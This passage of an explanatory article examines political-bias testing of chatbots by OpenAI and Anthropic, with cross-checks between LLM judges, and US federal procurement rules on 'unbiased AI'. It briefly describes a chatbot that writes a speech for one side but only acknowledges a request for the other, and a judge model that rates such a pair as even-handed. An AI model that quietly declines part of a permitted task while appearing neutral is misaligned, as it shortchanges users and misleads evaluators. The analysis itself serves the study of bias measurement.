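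OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the share would be higher among political responses alone. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. The test left out answers that use web search, where the choice of sources could matter most. An OpenAI model applied OpenAI's standard, so a low score shows that ChatGPT meets its developer's idea of neutrality, which others may not share.

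Anthropic's test for political bias uses paired prompts from opposing political sides, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges the responses. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check where GPT-5 also judged responses to a sample of 250 prompts. The two judges disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes counted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A model that wrote a speech for rent control but only acknowledged the request for a speech against it could therefore pass with GPT-5 and fail with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

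Publishing these methods at least lets critics examine them. An outside group could reuse the questions with judges from both parties and also test whether the answers change readers' opinions.

### The US order on "woke AI"

The US government has used its power as a customer to demand neutrality. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows federal agencies to buy only LLMs whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles" (Federal Register, 2025). The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be non-partisan and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

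Vendors can meet the last condition by disclosing documents such as the system prompt or test results. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the rules, it can charge the vendor for removing the system.

The order's idea of neutrality is itself politically contested. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of ideological dogma and includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to. Many Americans would regard a model that avoided those concepts as slanted to the right. The order also cites real distortions, such as an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures.

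The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, followed with detailed rules in December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must obtain a vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask about training, system prompts, filters and the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts. The rules expire after two years unless OMB extends them.

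The wording has changed as agencies turned the principles into contracts. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, named DEI in its first draft clause in March 2026 but dropped the reference in June, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft, and that the "unbiased AI principles" were one of the disputed points.

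The final clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans partisan judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases bias.

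But the government may test models for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and it may suspend a model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause is not yet a permanent regulation, and a formal rulemaking process will follow.

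The Pentagon has followed the order more closely. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a 20 October memo gave Pentagon buyers standard contract language to enforce the two principles and told them that compliance was mandatory. A developer that sells to both the Pentagon and civilian agencies may therefore face two different definitions of acceptable political behaviour.

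### Whether government pressure disperses influence or moves it

These rules apply to what the government buys, and the order's text advises restraint in regulating the private market. They could still affect the chatbots that citizens use. Writing separate instructions for federal customers costs a developer little, but training a separate model for them costs far more. A developer that changed its training to win federal contracts might therefore change its chatbot's answers for everybody. The public would have trouble finding out, because OMB's rules require vendors to give their documents to agencies but don't require anyone to publish them.

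Government pressure also differs from a single developer's slant because it reaches many developers at once. In the first illustration, pushing all chatbots in the same direction would double the effect from 0.16 to 0.32 points. In the second, it would make five independent advisers act as one. Competition would offer little protection, since users who switched chatbots would find the same slant.

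Government rules have the advantage that voters can remove a government but not the head of OpenAI, and someone has to check companies whose choices affect so many people. But an elected government has a particular interest in what chatbots tell voters about taxes, immigration and its own record, and if it can influence those answers, it can influence the election that is supposed to hold it to account.

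A government's demands on AI developers could also affect people in other countries. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had 32.1% of Russian visits to the seven chatbots in September 2026, so the Chinese government's demands could affect what many Russians read. OMB's rules let agencies ask whether a vendor has changed its model to comply with another government's regulations. People in Britain or Brazil, who mostly use American chatbots, have as much reason to ask what developers have changed to satisfy the US government.

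Disclosure requirements would disperse influence if the disclosures were public, because journalists, rival developers and opposition parties could look for slanted instructions. The power to suspend a model over "ideological content" instead gives influence to the officials who decide what counts as ideological. Researchers could look for that influence by asking a developer's public chatbot the same political questions before and after the developer wins a federal contract, and comparing any change with changes in chatbots whose developers have no such contract.
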